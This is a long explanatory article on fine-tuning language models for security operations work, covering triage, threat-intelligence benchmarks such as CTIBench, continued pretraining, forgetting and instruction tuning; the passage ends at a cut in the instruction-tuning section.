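# Fine-tuned language models as assistants for threat intelligence, incident triage and security compliance writing

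## The work of security teams and the models that assist them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, investigates signs of attack and responds to real attacks. Much of the job is reading and writing text, such as notices from detection tools, reports about attackers, case notes, and documents for auditors and regulators. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it one piece at a time, can do some of this work. Some teams use a general model such as OpenAI's GPT. Others use a specialised model, which is a general model that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on security text or tasks.

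Heavy workloads explain much of the interest in these models. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) report that analysts receive so many alerts that they struggle to pick out the genuine ones, and that labour accounts for 80% of security operations centre (SOC) budgets. They also cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide. Because these estimates vary so widely, they are better evidence that a shortage exists than of how large it is. The paper describes four tiers of SOC staff. Junior analysts in Tier 1 sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 investigates those that Tier 1 passes up, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for attackers who have not triggered an alert, and Tier 4 manages the operation.

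### One incident, from alert to notification

Suppose that a group of clinics runs a web portal where patients upload documents. At two in the morning, a detection tool raises an alert because the portal's web server has started a command shell, which web servers rarely need to do. An alert is a notice that some activity may be an attack. The Tier 1 analyst has to triage it, which means deciding whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. She makes the usual checks and finds that no administrator had planned maintenance and that the server has not done this before. The shell has also fetched a file from an unfamiliar address, so she escalates the alert.

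Her Tier 2 colleague turns to threat intelligence, the collected and analysed information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. A vendor's report from the previous week describes a criminal group that breaks into this same portal software. The report relies on a set of standard labels:

- a CVE number, which identifies the particular vulnerability in the portal software;
- a CWE number for the class of underlying flaw, here CWE-78, a failure to neutralise special characters before they reach an operating-system command;
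- a CVSS score for severity, here 9.8 out of 10;
- technique identifiers from ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains, here T1190 (exploiting a public-facing application) and T1053 (scheduling a task, so that the malware starts again after a reboot).

The vendor also supplies the report's contents in STIX, a format for sharing threat intelligence. A STIX file stores the group, its malware and its techniques as separate objects with typed links between them, and security software can load it without manual entry. Guided by T1053, the analyst looks for a scheduled task on the server and finds one. He also finds that patient files have left the network.

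Under EU law, the clinics must now notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours. A compliance officer drafts an account of what happened, whose data the attackers took and what the clinics have done about it. She must also address the relevant security controls, which are safeguards set out in standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53. The NIST control on repairing known flaws is relevant because a patch for the portal had been available for nine days and nobody had installed it.

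A language model could assist at each of these stages. For triage, it receives an alert with some context and returns a verdict with reasons. For threat intelligence, it receives a report and returns a summary or labels. For compliance writing, it receives the investigators' findings and the text of a law or standard, and returns a draft. The consequences of a mistake differ considerably between these tasks. A wrongly closed alert leaves the attacker inside the network, while a wrong technique number sends an analyst looking for traces that are not there. A false sentence in the notification becomes a false statement to a regulator, for which the clinics are responsible.

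### How the models produce text

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT and LLaMA, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights, predict the next token. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the network computes a probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This process generates an answer such as "CWE-78" a few characters at a time without checking that the number exists or fits the flaw, so it can also produce an invented CVE number that looks exactly like a real one.

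Unlike a model that only predicts the next token, Google's T5 has an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so its representation of each token draws on the words both before and after it. The decoder then uses that representation to generate the output token by token. T5 treats every task as converting one text into another, such as a sentence from a threat report into the technique ID "T1053". This suits tasks in which the input is complete and the output short, provided that the team has labelled pairs to train on. A next-token model treats instructions, documents and answer as one continuous sequence, so it is better suited to long drafts, follow-up questions and investigations that take several steps. Either type can do the other's work, but less conveniently. Encoder-only models, of which Google's BERT is the best known, turn a log line or a sentence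 into a list of numbers instead of generating text. A small classifier can then use those numbers to produce a label.

Researchers have mostly used next-token models. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity*, reviewed more than 300 works and counted 86 uses of GPT-3.5, 56 of GPT-4 and 38 of LLaMA, compared with three of CodeT5, a relative of T5 for program code. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*, write that the encoder-decoder design is used mainly for translation and speech recognition.

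Teams can adapt such a model to security work through prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning. With prompting, the analyst words the instruction carefully, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model stays as it was. With retrieval, a search program fetches relevant documents, such as last week's vendor report, and adds them to the model's input when the question arrives. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, and the change persists from one question to the next. Developers can reduce the computing needed with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest frozen, or they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Few teams would train a security model from scratch; Zhang and colleagues note that the usual practice is to start from a general model. For the clinics, retrieval is the obvious way to bring in a report that appeared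 after the model's training ended, and fine-tuning makes more sense for a skill that stays the same from week to week, such as labelling techniques in the house format. Because a product can combine these methods, it can take some work to establish which of them produced a good test result.

### Precision, recall and F1

Most results on triage and on extracting information from reports are precision, recall and F1 scores. Suppose four of ten alerts are real attacks. An assistant escalates five of the ten, and three of those are real.

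Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, here 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real attacks that the assistant escalated, here 3/4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an assistant cannot get a high F1 by escalating everything.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 7/10 here. It is a poor guide when attacks are rare. If one alert in a hundred is real, an assistant that closes every alert is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. F1 also has a weakness because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a SOC analyst's time, while a missed attack may lead to the loss of the patient files, so two assistants with the same F1 can differ greatly in value.

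### What the CTIBench tasks ask

Many of the specialised models come with scores on CTIBench, a set of threat intelligence tests that Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) built at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Four of its tasks turn up most often.

The knowledge test, CTI-MCQ, has 2,500 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote most of them from pages of ATT&CK, the CWE list and similar sources. Human annotators then removed questions with several right answers and corrected wrong answer keys. The test largely measures memory, and asking the models to reason before answering did not consistently improve their scores.

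In root cause mapping (CTI-RCM), a model reads the description of a vulnerability and picks its CWE class from a list of more than 900. In one worked example, a media server's XML parser is open to an "XML External Entity" attack. Most of the description covers what an attacker could do with the flaw: read files, capture passwords, run commands. MITRE advises ignoring these effects and looking for the weakness itself, which is CWE-611. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) takes strong scores on this task as a sign of grounded reasoning rather than superficial keyword matching. That seems too generous for at least some items, since MITRE itself found CWE-611 through a text search for the name of the attack.

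In the severity task, CTI-VSP, the model again receives a description and returns eight ratings in the CVSS format, which cover, for example, whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether he needs an account first, and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality. An ordinary program converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, and the measure is how far this score is from the official one on average. In 2024 the best of the five models compared, Gemini 1.5, was off by 1.09 points on average, and GPT-4 was off by 1.31. All five overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. They did worst on ratings such as the privileges an attacker needs, probably because short descriptions often leave these out.

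Technique extraction, CTI-ATE, is the task closest to what the Tier 2 analyst did with the vendor's report. The model receives a paragraph about a piece of malware and returns every ATT&CK technique in it. For Janicab, a Mac trojan that records audio, takes screenshots, restarts itself through a scheduled job and has a valid Apple developer signature, the right answer is a set of four identifiers. The task covers 60 descriptions and is scored by F1. GPT-4 reached 0.64 and the small LLaMA3-8B only 0.16, although their scores on the multiple-choice questions were much closer, at 71.0% and 61.3%. In a fifth task, the model identifies the group responsible for an attack, using 50 reports with the names removed.

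A later benchmark, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), rebuilt the tasks with newer data and fewer duplicates and found the same gap between knowing facts and applying them. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B answered 74.7% of the multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly but named the right technique in only 5.6% of attack scenarios. GPT-5, then among the strongest models, scored 92.0% and 76.0%. A good multiple-choice score is thus weak evidence that a small model can label a report. Such scores are also among the easiest for developers to provide, because only the knowledge and root-cause tasks suit a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025).

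*AthenaBench* also added a task in which the model recommends defences against a described attack, and GPT-5 scored an F1 of only 32.6 out of 100 on it. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) objects that GPT wrote most of the scenarios, in language too technical for a first responder.

CTIBench covers only part of the work at the clinics. None of its tasks involves closing or escalating an alert, or writing to a regulator. Even within threat intelligence, *CTIConnect* (2025) notes that CTIBench tested models without retrieval, whereas an analyst would have the ATT&CK catalogue open. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) instead uses tasks from industrial practice, from triage through deep search to drafting a report.

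### From security versions of BERT to the models of 2026

The earliest specialised models were versions of BERT: CyBERT in 2021, then SecureBERT, *CySecBERT* (2022) and CTI-BERT. SecureBERT's developers trained it on 1.1 billion words of security text, and *Large Language Model (LLM) for Telecommunications* (2024) reports that it beat the general model RoBERTa at filling in missing words in security sentences. Meta's release of LLaMA let researchers build conversational assistants, and HackMentor was an early one. *CyberPal.AI* (2024) followed, trained on instructions that drew on expert knowledge. Trend Micro's Primus and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B came out in 2025, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) were more open with *RedSage*, publishing their data and code along with the model, which they trained on 11.7 billion tokens of filtered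 web text and 266,000 synthetic conversations. The BERT line also continues with Cisco's *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), trained on more than 13 billion tokens of text.

Commercial developers have specialised their models in other ways. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, reported a lead of at least 11% on CTI-MCQ and credited it to the model's connection to Google's threat databases, which is closer to retrieval than to fine-tuning. OpenAI did fine-tune its models, but at first largely to make them refuse less. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes a variant that refuses less often and has an added ability to analyse compiled software. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) stated that the new Cyber model was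 not meant to be much more capable than the general GPT-5.5, and recommended the general model for most defensive work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, from November 2026, does outperform the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. However, it specialises in finding vulnerabilities and developing working attacks on them, and researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI is widening early tests of Astra for defensive work, in which it includes incident investigation.

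## Training a model on security text

In continued pretraining, developers take a model that already predicts general text well and train it further on documents from one field. The right answer at each position is the next token of the document, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B this way from Llama 3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* describes how Cisco prepared the training data, but the company kept the data private.

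### From a web crawl to 5.1 billion tokens

Only a small part of the web is about security. Developers in other fields often have tens or hundreds of billions of tokens for this kind of training, while earlier security models had fewer than 2 billion. Cisco therefore built its own crawler. It started from a list of security websites, and it saved a page and followed its links only if the page passed a relevance test. Separate programs collected material from valuable sites that an ordinary crawler handles badly. The crawl produced more than 4 TiB of raw data.

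The first relevance test looked for any of about 800 security terms. It missed little but let in many irrelevant pages. Cisco then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite label 26,000 documents, half relevant and half not, and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.924 on documents held back for testing. Because Gemini supplied the labels, this score probably measures agreement with Gemini more than agreement with a security expert.

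Other programs converted the files to plain text, dropped the unusable ones, deleted repeated paragraphs and replaced personal data. Cisco also gave extra weight to good text about attackers' tactics and techniques by including it more than once. The processing removed about 90% of the files and left just under 25 GiB of text, about 0.6% of the original volume, or 5.1 billion tokens. The company set aside 1% for testing and trained the model on the rest.

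Removing duplicate text from the training data can improve the model. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Primus*, the paper behind Trend Micro's model, that about five-sixths of the security text they had taken from the web was duplicated. They trained the same model on two samples of 0.23 billion tokens each, one with the duplicates removed and one with them left in. The version trained without duplicates did clearly better on multiple-choice security questions.

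### Why web filters reject security text

Cisco could have avoided most of the crawling by searching FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, but decided against it because the cleaning removes text that security teams need. FineWeb keeps a page only if a language detector gives it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. Cisco's report reproduces a CVE entry that scores below that. The entry concerns MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and has one sentence of description. The rest is version numbers, package names and links.

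Many filters also use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. High perplexity often means that a page is garbled, but code, abbreviations and sentence fragments raise it too. Another well-known quality filter rejected an ATT&CK page about stealing passwords from a Linux machine's memory, which is full of file paths and includes a search command. When Cisco tested such filters on 1,000 documents from its crawl, they rejected pages from both the CVE and ATT&CK databases, so the company dropped most of the filters. Yu and colleagues similarly adopted a standard set of cleaning rules but left out the one that discards any document containing a curly bracket.

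### What the training rewards

For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the weights θ to make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₖ log P_θ(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Each token adds a penalty that depends on the probability the model gave it. Suppose an advisory describes a command-injection flaw and ends with "CWE-78". The penalty for the token "78" is about 3.0 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, and about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make "78" more likely after such a description. After many such advisories, the link between the description and the number is fairly strong.

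This is the same loss that Meta used to create Llama. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen, 2025) uses it to teach a model electronics, and points out that it continues the original training without favouring any particular task. The loss has no term for truth, so a token from a mistaken blog post counts as much as one from MITRE's own page. This is why developers put so much work into choosing the text.

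### What Foundation-Sec-8B gained and lost

Cisco compared the new model with its parent on several tests, averaging ten runs of each security test. Suryanto and colleagues, who have no stake in Cisco's model, later ran many of the same tests on both models while evaluating RedSage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the training.

| Test | Cisco's measurement | Suryanto and colleagues |
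|---|---|---|
| Matching a CVE description to its CWE class | 63.0 → 72.0 | 65.8 → 75.4 |
| Threat intelligence questions (CTI-MCQ) | 62.3 → 66.2 | 61.1 → 62.4 |
| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 → 84.8 | 84.2 → 86.6 |
| Security questions partly from a contest for experts (SecBench) | 73.5 → 72.3 | 72.8 → 69.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.7 → 59.3 | 66.3 → 63.6 |

The large gain on CVE descriptions is reliable. It brought the model level with Llama 3.1-70B, which scored 70.9% in Cisco's tests. This task is also the closest to the training text, since vulnerability databases often print a description and its CWE number side by side. The gain on threat intelligence questions looks much less reliable, at 3.9 points in one set of measurements and 1.3 in the other.

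SecBench is the exception. Cisco's drop of 1.2 points is about the size of the variation between runs, but the second team found a drop of 2.9. Training on five billion tokens of security text seems to have made the model slightly worse at one security exam, so "security knowledge" is evidently too broad a description of what it acquired.

### Why earlier knowledge fades

The lower score on MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects, is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting. A model does not store each subject separately, so the weights that help it predict a CVE entry also help it predict a history book. The loss counts only mistakes on the new text, so a change to the weights that improves the prediction of CVE entries lowers the loss even if it damages the prediction of history.

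Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show the effect in miniature. They taught a tiny model four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. By the end of each stage its accuracy on the previous tasks had collapsed. The remedy they tested is replay, which means mixing in text from the earlier training, so that the total loss becomes

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

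where λ sets how strongly the old text counts. With replay, the tiny model kept all four skills.

Outside developers rarely have the text a model was originally trained on, because companies such as Meta do not publish it. Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. They gave a small Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passable imitations of web pages, stories and code. They then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. The model showed almost no forgetting on three tests of general knowledge and science. Ordinary next-token training on text from a different model's training data increased the forgetting.

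The amount of replay can be small. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) used invented biographies and found that a 10% share preserved a substantial amount of the earlier knowledge. For the same amount of text, covering more people worked better than repeating a few. *When to Review* (2026) schedules each old example individually, as flashcard programs do, on the grounds that some facts are forgotten much faster than others.

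Model size, however, is one limit on replay. A language model can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, and Marek and colleagues found that small models already trained on very large amounts of text could learn new knowledge only by losing old knowledge. This could matter for the security models, which tend to be small. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, the parent of RedSage, on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter. In the experiments, the most saturated model had been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and one with ample spare capacity had been trained on 20. But those models had a few million parameters, and it is unclear at what point an 8-billion-parameter model begins to run out of capacity.

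Some of the damage may have a simpler cause. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced forgetting largely to the output embeddings, the lists of numbers from which a model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The affected tokens were those that the new text hardly ever used. This is plausible because a word that never occurs in security advisories is always a wrong answer during training, so the updates keep lowering its score and never raise it. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups, on models of up to 12 billion parameters, without reusing any old text.

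Developers can also limit forgetting by changing the model less during training. *CySecBERT* used a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, along with fewer steps and less data than BERT's original training. Marek and colleagues confirm that a low rate reduces forgetting, though training then takes longer. A company that builds its own general model can also include the specialist text from the start, which is not possible for security teams that begin with somebody else's model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that this early exposure kept its advantage at every level of replay tested.

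### Primus and RedSage: filtered web text and curated text

Yu and colleagues began with a curated corpus of 191 million tokens. About half of it was vulnerability entries, and much of the rest came from the websites of security companies. They used this corpus to train a classifier, ran the classifier over FineWeb and kept 2.57 billion tokens after removing duplicates. They report that training on both corpora together improved the aggregate score by 15.88%.

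The 15.88% gain is in an aggregate score that adds the results of six tests and subtracts the result of a seventh, the average error on CVSS severity scores, which is measured in CVSS points rather than percentages. The severity error fell from 1.27 points to 1.09, which accounts for about half of the 15.88%. On the five tests that measure plain accuracy, the average gain was just under three percentage points. That is still progress, and the drop in severity error is useful in itself, but the accuracy gain is much smaller than the 15.88% suggests.

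Continued pretraining also weakened Primus's ability to follow instructions, which MMLU does not measure. Meta had already trained the parent model, a version of Llama, to follow instructions, but Primus tended to continue the user's text instead of answering. Further training on 835 example conversations and tasks brought its score on a conversation test to 7.91 out of 10, compared with 8.35 for the parent. Yu and colleagues then merged the weights of the two models in a ratio of three to one, which raised the score to 8.29 and kept most of the security gains.

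For RedSage, Suryanto and colleagues also searched FineWeb, but on a larger scale. Their classifier picked out 89.8 billion tokens of security text. To limit forgetting, they added general educational text equal to 30% of each portion, then removed duplicates. Their budget allowed for only the most recent quarter of the resulting text, the 11.7-billion-token corpus. They separately curated a collection of up to 850 million tokens, including MITRE's catalogues, hacking tutorials, manuals for command-line tools and vulnerability records.

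The parent model, Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged 80.8% on nine security tests. Training it on the web text alone raised this to 82.7%, on the curated text alone to 84.5%, and on both to 84.6%. Adding the web text to the curated text therefore gained about 0.1 points, even though there was more than ten times as much web text. On matching CVE descriptions to CWE classes, the web text alone raised the score by 4 points and the curated text alone by 15.

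This seems to support Cisco's complaint that general web collections are poor in vulnerability text. But Yu and colleagues found the reverse. Their filtered web text improved the same task by nearly 8 points and their curated corpus by only 2, even though half of the curated corpus was vulnerability entries. Differences in the parent models or in the format of the entries might explain this. So might contamination, since vulnerability records can contain the answers to the test questions.

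The general text did not fully preserve RedSage's general abilities. Its average on six general tests fell from 70.9% to 69.2% after continued pretraining, with the largest drop on a test of common-sense reasoning. Part of the reason may be that its replay was ordinary next-token training on a substitute corpus, the method that backfired in the Verilog experiment.

RedSage was trained on its augmented examples after continued pretraining. A "planner" program built on a large Llama model took each piece of the curated text and proposed skills that the text could be used to teach, such as analysing a vulnerability or composing a command. A second program turned each proposal into a conversation between a user and an expert. This produced 266,000 conversations from about 28,600 documents. Because the data are public, others can check and reuse the method, which Cisco's closed corpus does not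 allow.

In the RedSage results for the same nine tests, Cisco's training on 5.1 billion tokens raised Llama 3.1-8B's score from 75.4% to 76.9%. Qwen3-8B-Base, with no security training, scored 80.8%. Choosing the newer base model would have gained a developer more than three times as much as Cisco's training did.

### MiST: a small corpus rewritten many times

If most of the improvement comes from curated text, a developer might try to get more out of that text instead of collecting more from the web. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The researchers call their method mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and instruction tuning that uses text written for the purpose. The loss is still next-token prediction.

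Their starting corpus has only 64.7 million tokens, about an eightieth of Cisco's. It includes 157,000 CVE records, MITRE's catalogues, NIST publications, rules for detecting attacks in logs, and threat reports. A general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewrote this material in four ways:

- paraphrases of the original document;
- explanations in the style of a textbook chapter or a professional blog post;
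- short questions and answers, with two further rounds to cover what the first had missed;
- explanations of why a record has the CVSS score, CWE class or ATT&CK technique that it has.

In the last case, the prompt supplied the correct labels so that the generator would explain them rather than invent its own. The same model then graded every text for accuracy, relevance and coherence, and the developers discarded any that scored below 8 out of 10 overall. The corpus, including a little general instruction data, came to 976 million tokens. Mid-training the 8-billion-parameter version took a little over two hours on a single machine with eight high-end processors.

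After full training, the 8-billion-parameter MiST averaged 61.7% on 13 security tests, 13.1 points higher than Qwen3-8B. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 63.2%, a gain of 8.6 points. The smaller model's average on four general tests also rose, from 82.5% to 85.8%, although it became slightly worse at following precise instructions.

These gains come from the whole training process, including the instruction tuning after mid-training. The paper's ablations (experiments that leave out one component at a time) separate the effects of these two steps. Ovadia and colleagues gave the plain Qwen base model the same instruction tuning without any mid-training, and it scored 57.6%, already 9 points above Qwen3-8B. With mid-training first, the score at this stage was 62.4%. Mid-training therefore contributed 4.8 points, about a third of the improvement. It helped most with extracting ATT&CK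 techniques, where it added 15.7 points, and with telling vulnerable code from its repaired version, where accuracy rose from 2.9% to 14.0%.

Another experiment compared the synthetic corpus with raw text. The team combined its starting corpus with the Primus data to get 2.4 billion tokens, trained the same base model on them and applied the same instruction tuning. MiST did better on nearly all of the tests with less than half the tokens. This is good evidence for the method, but the two corpora differ in content as well as form. Training on the 64.7 million original tokens alone, repeated as needed, would have shown more clearly how much the rewriting itself helps.

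The developers also tested the four kinds of rewriting separately. Paraphrases alone gave 60.3%, textbook-style explanations 59.2%, explanations of labels 58.8%, and questions and answers 58.7%. Leaving out any one of the four lowered the result by between 1.4 and 2.8 points. The largest drop came from removing the explanations of labels, although they made up only 7.5% of the corpus, compared with 63% for the textbook-style texts. Starting from a base model gave a result 1.8 points higher than starting from one that had already been instruction-tuned.

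The results have some caveats, several of which the paper acknowledges. The same model generated and graded the training text, so errors it cannot recognise could remain in that text. The team removed the CVE records used in two of the tests and any training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test, but such checks miss paraphrases, and the corpus is largely paraphrased text. None of the tests involved sorting alerts or reading logs.

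### When the facts change every day

New vulnerability records keep appearing after training ends for all four models. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one count of the CVE entries published in 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November, while another stood at 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Google's figures, reported in *Google* (Greig, 2026), show monthly disclosures rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, or almost 350 a day. Foundation-Sec-8B dates from 2025, so it was not trained on any of the 2026 entries.

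Existing entries also change. The MediaWiki record that failed the language filter first appeared in 2017, and its maintainers last modified it in 2024. A model trained in between would have learned the older text, and further training cannot easily delete it. If an analyst at the clinics asks about a CVE number from last week, the model will probably produce a fluent description anyway.

Training can still teach a model how descriptions of flaws relate to a fairly stable list of weaknesses. The CVE-to-CWE test requires this ability, which should carry over to newly discovered flaws. The thousands of old CVE records in these corpora are probably most useful as worked examples of this task. Retrieval remains the better method for finding facts about a particular flaw and for answering the questions that decide what to patch first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists these questions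 as whether attackers are using the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and what losing that system would do to the business. The answers can change overnight, and the last two are specific to each organisation.

Some developers prefer to keep updating the weights. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends regular continued pretraining on new advisories, partly because models use very long inputs unreliably, which limits how much retrieval can supply. It suggests LoRA to keep costs down and reduce forgetting. However, when Marek and colleagues tried LoRA on a small model, it learned less and forgot more than full training. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which presents a very small Spanish-language security model, proposes as future work adding each month's new CVE entries to a replay corpus and training on that.

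Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for small models, since the entire MiST pipeline takes about seven hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Checking the result is harder, because each update can damage something that worked the month before, and the instruction tuning may need repeating too. Attackers also move faster than a monthly schedule. Google's researchers told Greig that hackers are getting better at using AI to study new patches and attack the flaws those patches fix. At the clinics, the patch for the portal came out nine days before the intruders arrived, so a model updated once a month could easily have missed it.

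## Training a model to carry out security tasks

After continued pretraining, a model can continue a security document but may not do what an analyst asks. If it is given the description of a flaw and the question "Which CWE class is this?", it may write more questions instead of an answer. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on pairs of requests and good answers. For the flaw in the clinics' portal, the request would contain the CVE description and the question, and the answer would be "CWE-78", perhaps with a sentence of explanation.

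This training again uses the next-token loss, but developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer. The loss compares the model's predictions with one particular wording, so it penalizes even a correct answer that is worded differently.

A team can train T5 the same way, or start instead from Flan-T5, which Google made by instruction-tuning T5 on a large collection of general tasks.

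### Building instructions from expert knowledge

Writing hundreds of thousands of such pairs by hand is impractical, so most developers have a large model write them. IBM's *CyberPal.AI* found that a model given a raw document tends to ask about a single passage and miss how different records relate to each other. Security experts instead wrote schemas that specify which fields of a record to use, what to ask about them and how the answer should proceed.

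For ATT&CK, a program followed the catalogue's own links from a piece of malware to the techniques it uses and on to the attacker's goal, then filled in a template with a step-by-step answer. This step used no language model, so it could not introduce invented links. Other sources needed a language model, including BRON, a graph that joins ATT&CK, CWE, CVE and several other catalogues through millions of links, too many to teach one by one. A large "teacher" model received the descriptions of two entries and explained whether and how they were related. The researchers included unrelated pairs so that the student model would have to judge from the descriptions instead of always finding a connection. For Sigma, an open format for detection rules, the teacher explained step by step which attack a rule would detect.

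This produced 152,874 instructions. About 70% came from BRON and ATT&CK, and only 4,500 came from threat reports. Models then rewrote some into harder or different instructions, and an evaluator model rejected any that the source document did not support. The final set had about 400,000 instructions.

The tuned models improved on the models they were built from by up to 24% on average in tests that resembled the training tasks, and by up to 10% on public security benchmarks. The lower figure is the better guide for a SOC because its questions will rarely follow the training templates.

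### Choosing which examples to use

Training on more examples does not always improve a model. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to write 50,000 training pairs from 3,406 entries in CVE, CWE and ATT&CK. Two general models were then each tuned on the full set, 2,500 random pairs or 2,500 selected pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two CTIBench tasks.

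| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge questions | Qwen2.5-7B, CVE to CWE | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge questions | Llama-3.1-8B, CVE to CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| All 50,000 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| 2,500 at random | 54.0 | 49.4 | 16.8 | 44.8 |
| 2,500 chosen | 66.2 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 61.4 |

The random examples made both models worse. Guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so Llama probably scored 16.8% because it stopped answering in the required format, not because it lost that much knowledge. With batches of 128 and two passes over the data, 2,500 examples produce only about 40 weight updates, which may be enough to disrupt a model's existing behavior without establishing new behavior.

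The selection of training examples has two stages. The first scores each example on how closely its style matches the target model's own answers and on whether entries retrieved from CVE, CWE and ATT&CK support its claims. The second computes each example's gradient, which indicates how training on it would change the model's weights, and picks a subset whose gradients together resemble those of a sample of the target tasks. It chooses the subset as a whole because ranking examples one at a time, though easier, tends to select many near-duplicates.

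For Llama, most of the benefit came from the style and fact check. Without it, the model scored 53.1% and 56.3% on the two tasks, slightly below its results with no tuning. Without the gradient stage, it still reached 57.9% and 59.9%. The gains over the full set are small, and Llama did better on the knowledge questions with 500 chosen examples (61.3%) than with 2,500. The method also favours the tasks it selects for, so a team that wants a different skill needs labelled examples of it and has to rerun the selection.

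### LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For each one, the computer must hold a gradient and usually some running statistics as well, so training takes several times as much memory as running the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. If W₀ is one of the network's weight matrices, the tuned model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are much thinner matrices. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. The saving has a cost, because BA can alter the matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions. LoRA rests on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task requires only a few.

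QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each and keeps B and A at higher precision. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this shrinks the weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card.

*Fine-tuning of Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Huang, 2025) compares full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA on Llama 3. Huang trained the model on 80% of CyberMetric's 10,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy was 37% for the untuned model, 76.2% with full fine-tuning, 84.0% with LoRA and 84.3% with QLoRA.

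Huang used a learning rate about 14 times higher for LoRA and QLoRA than for full tuning, and larger batches, so the lower score for full tuning could be due to the settings. The 37% is also strangely low. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, gets 83% to 85% on other selections of CyberMetric questions. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer with a single letter in the requested format, and the tuned models scored about the same as Meta's untuned Instruct model.

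The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is more useful because both runs used the same settings. Their results were similar, so compressing the frozen weights, as QLoRA does, did no measurable harm on this test. It is less clear whether LoRA can replace full tuning for larger bodies of knowledge, since Marek and colleagues got poor results with it on a small model.

### Teaching new facts at this stage

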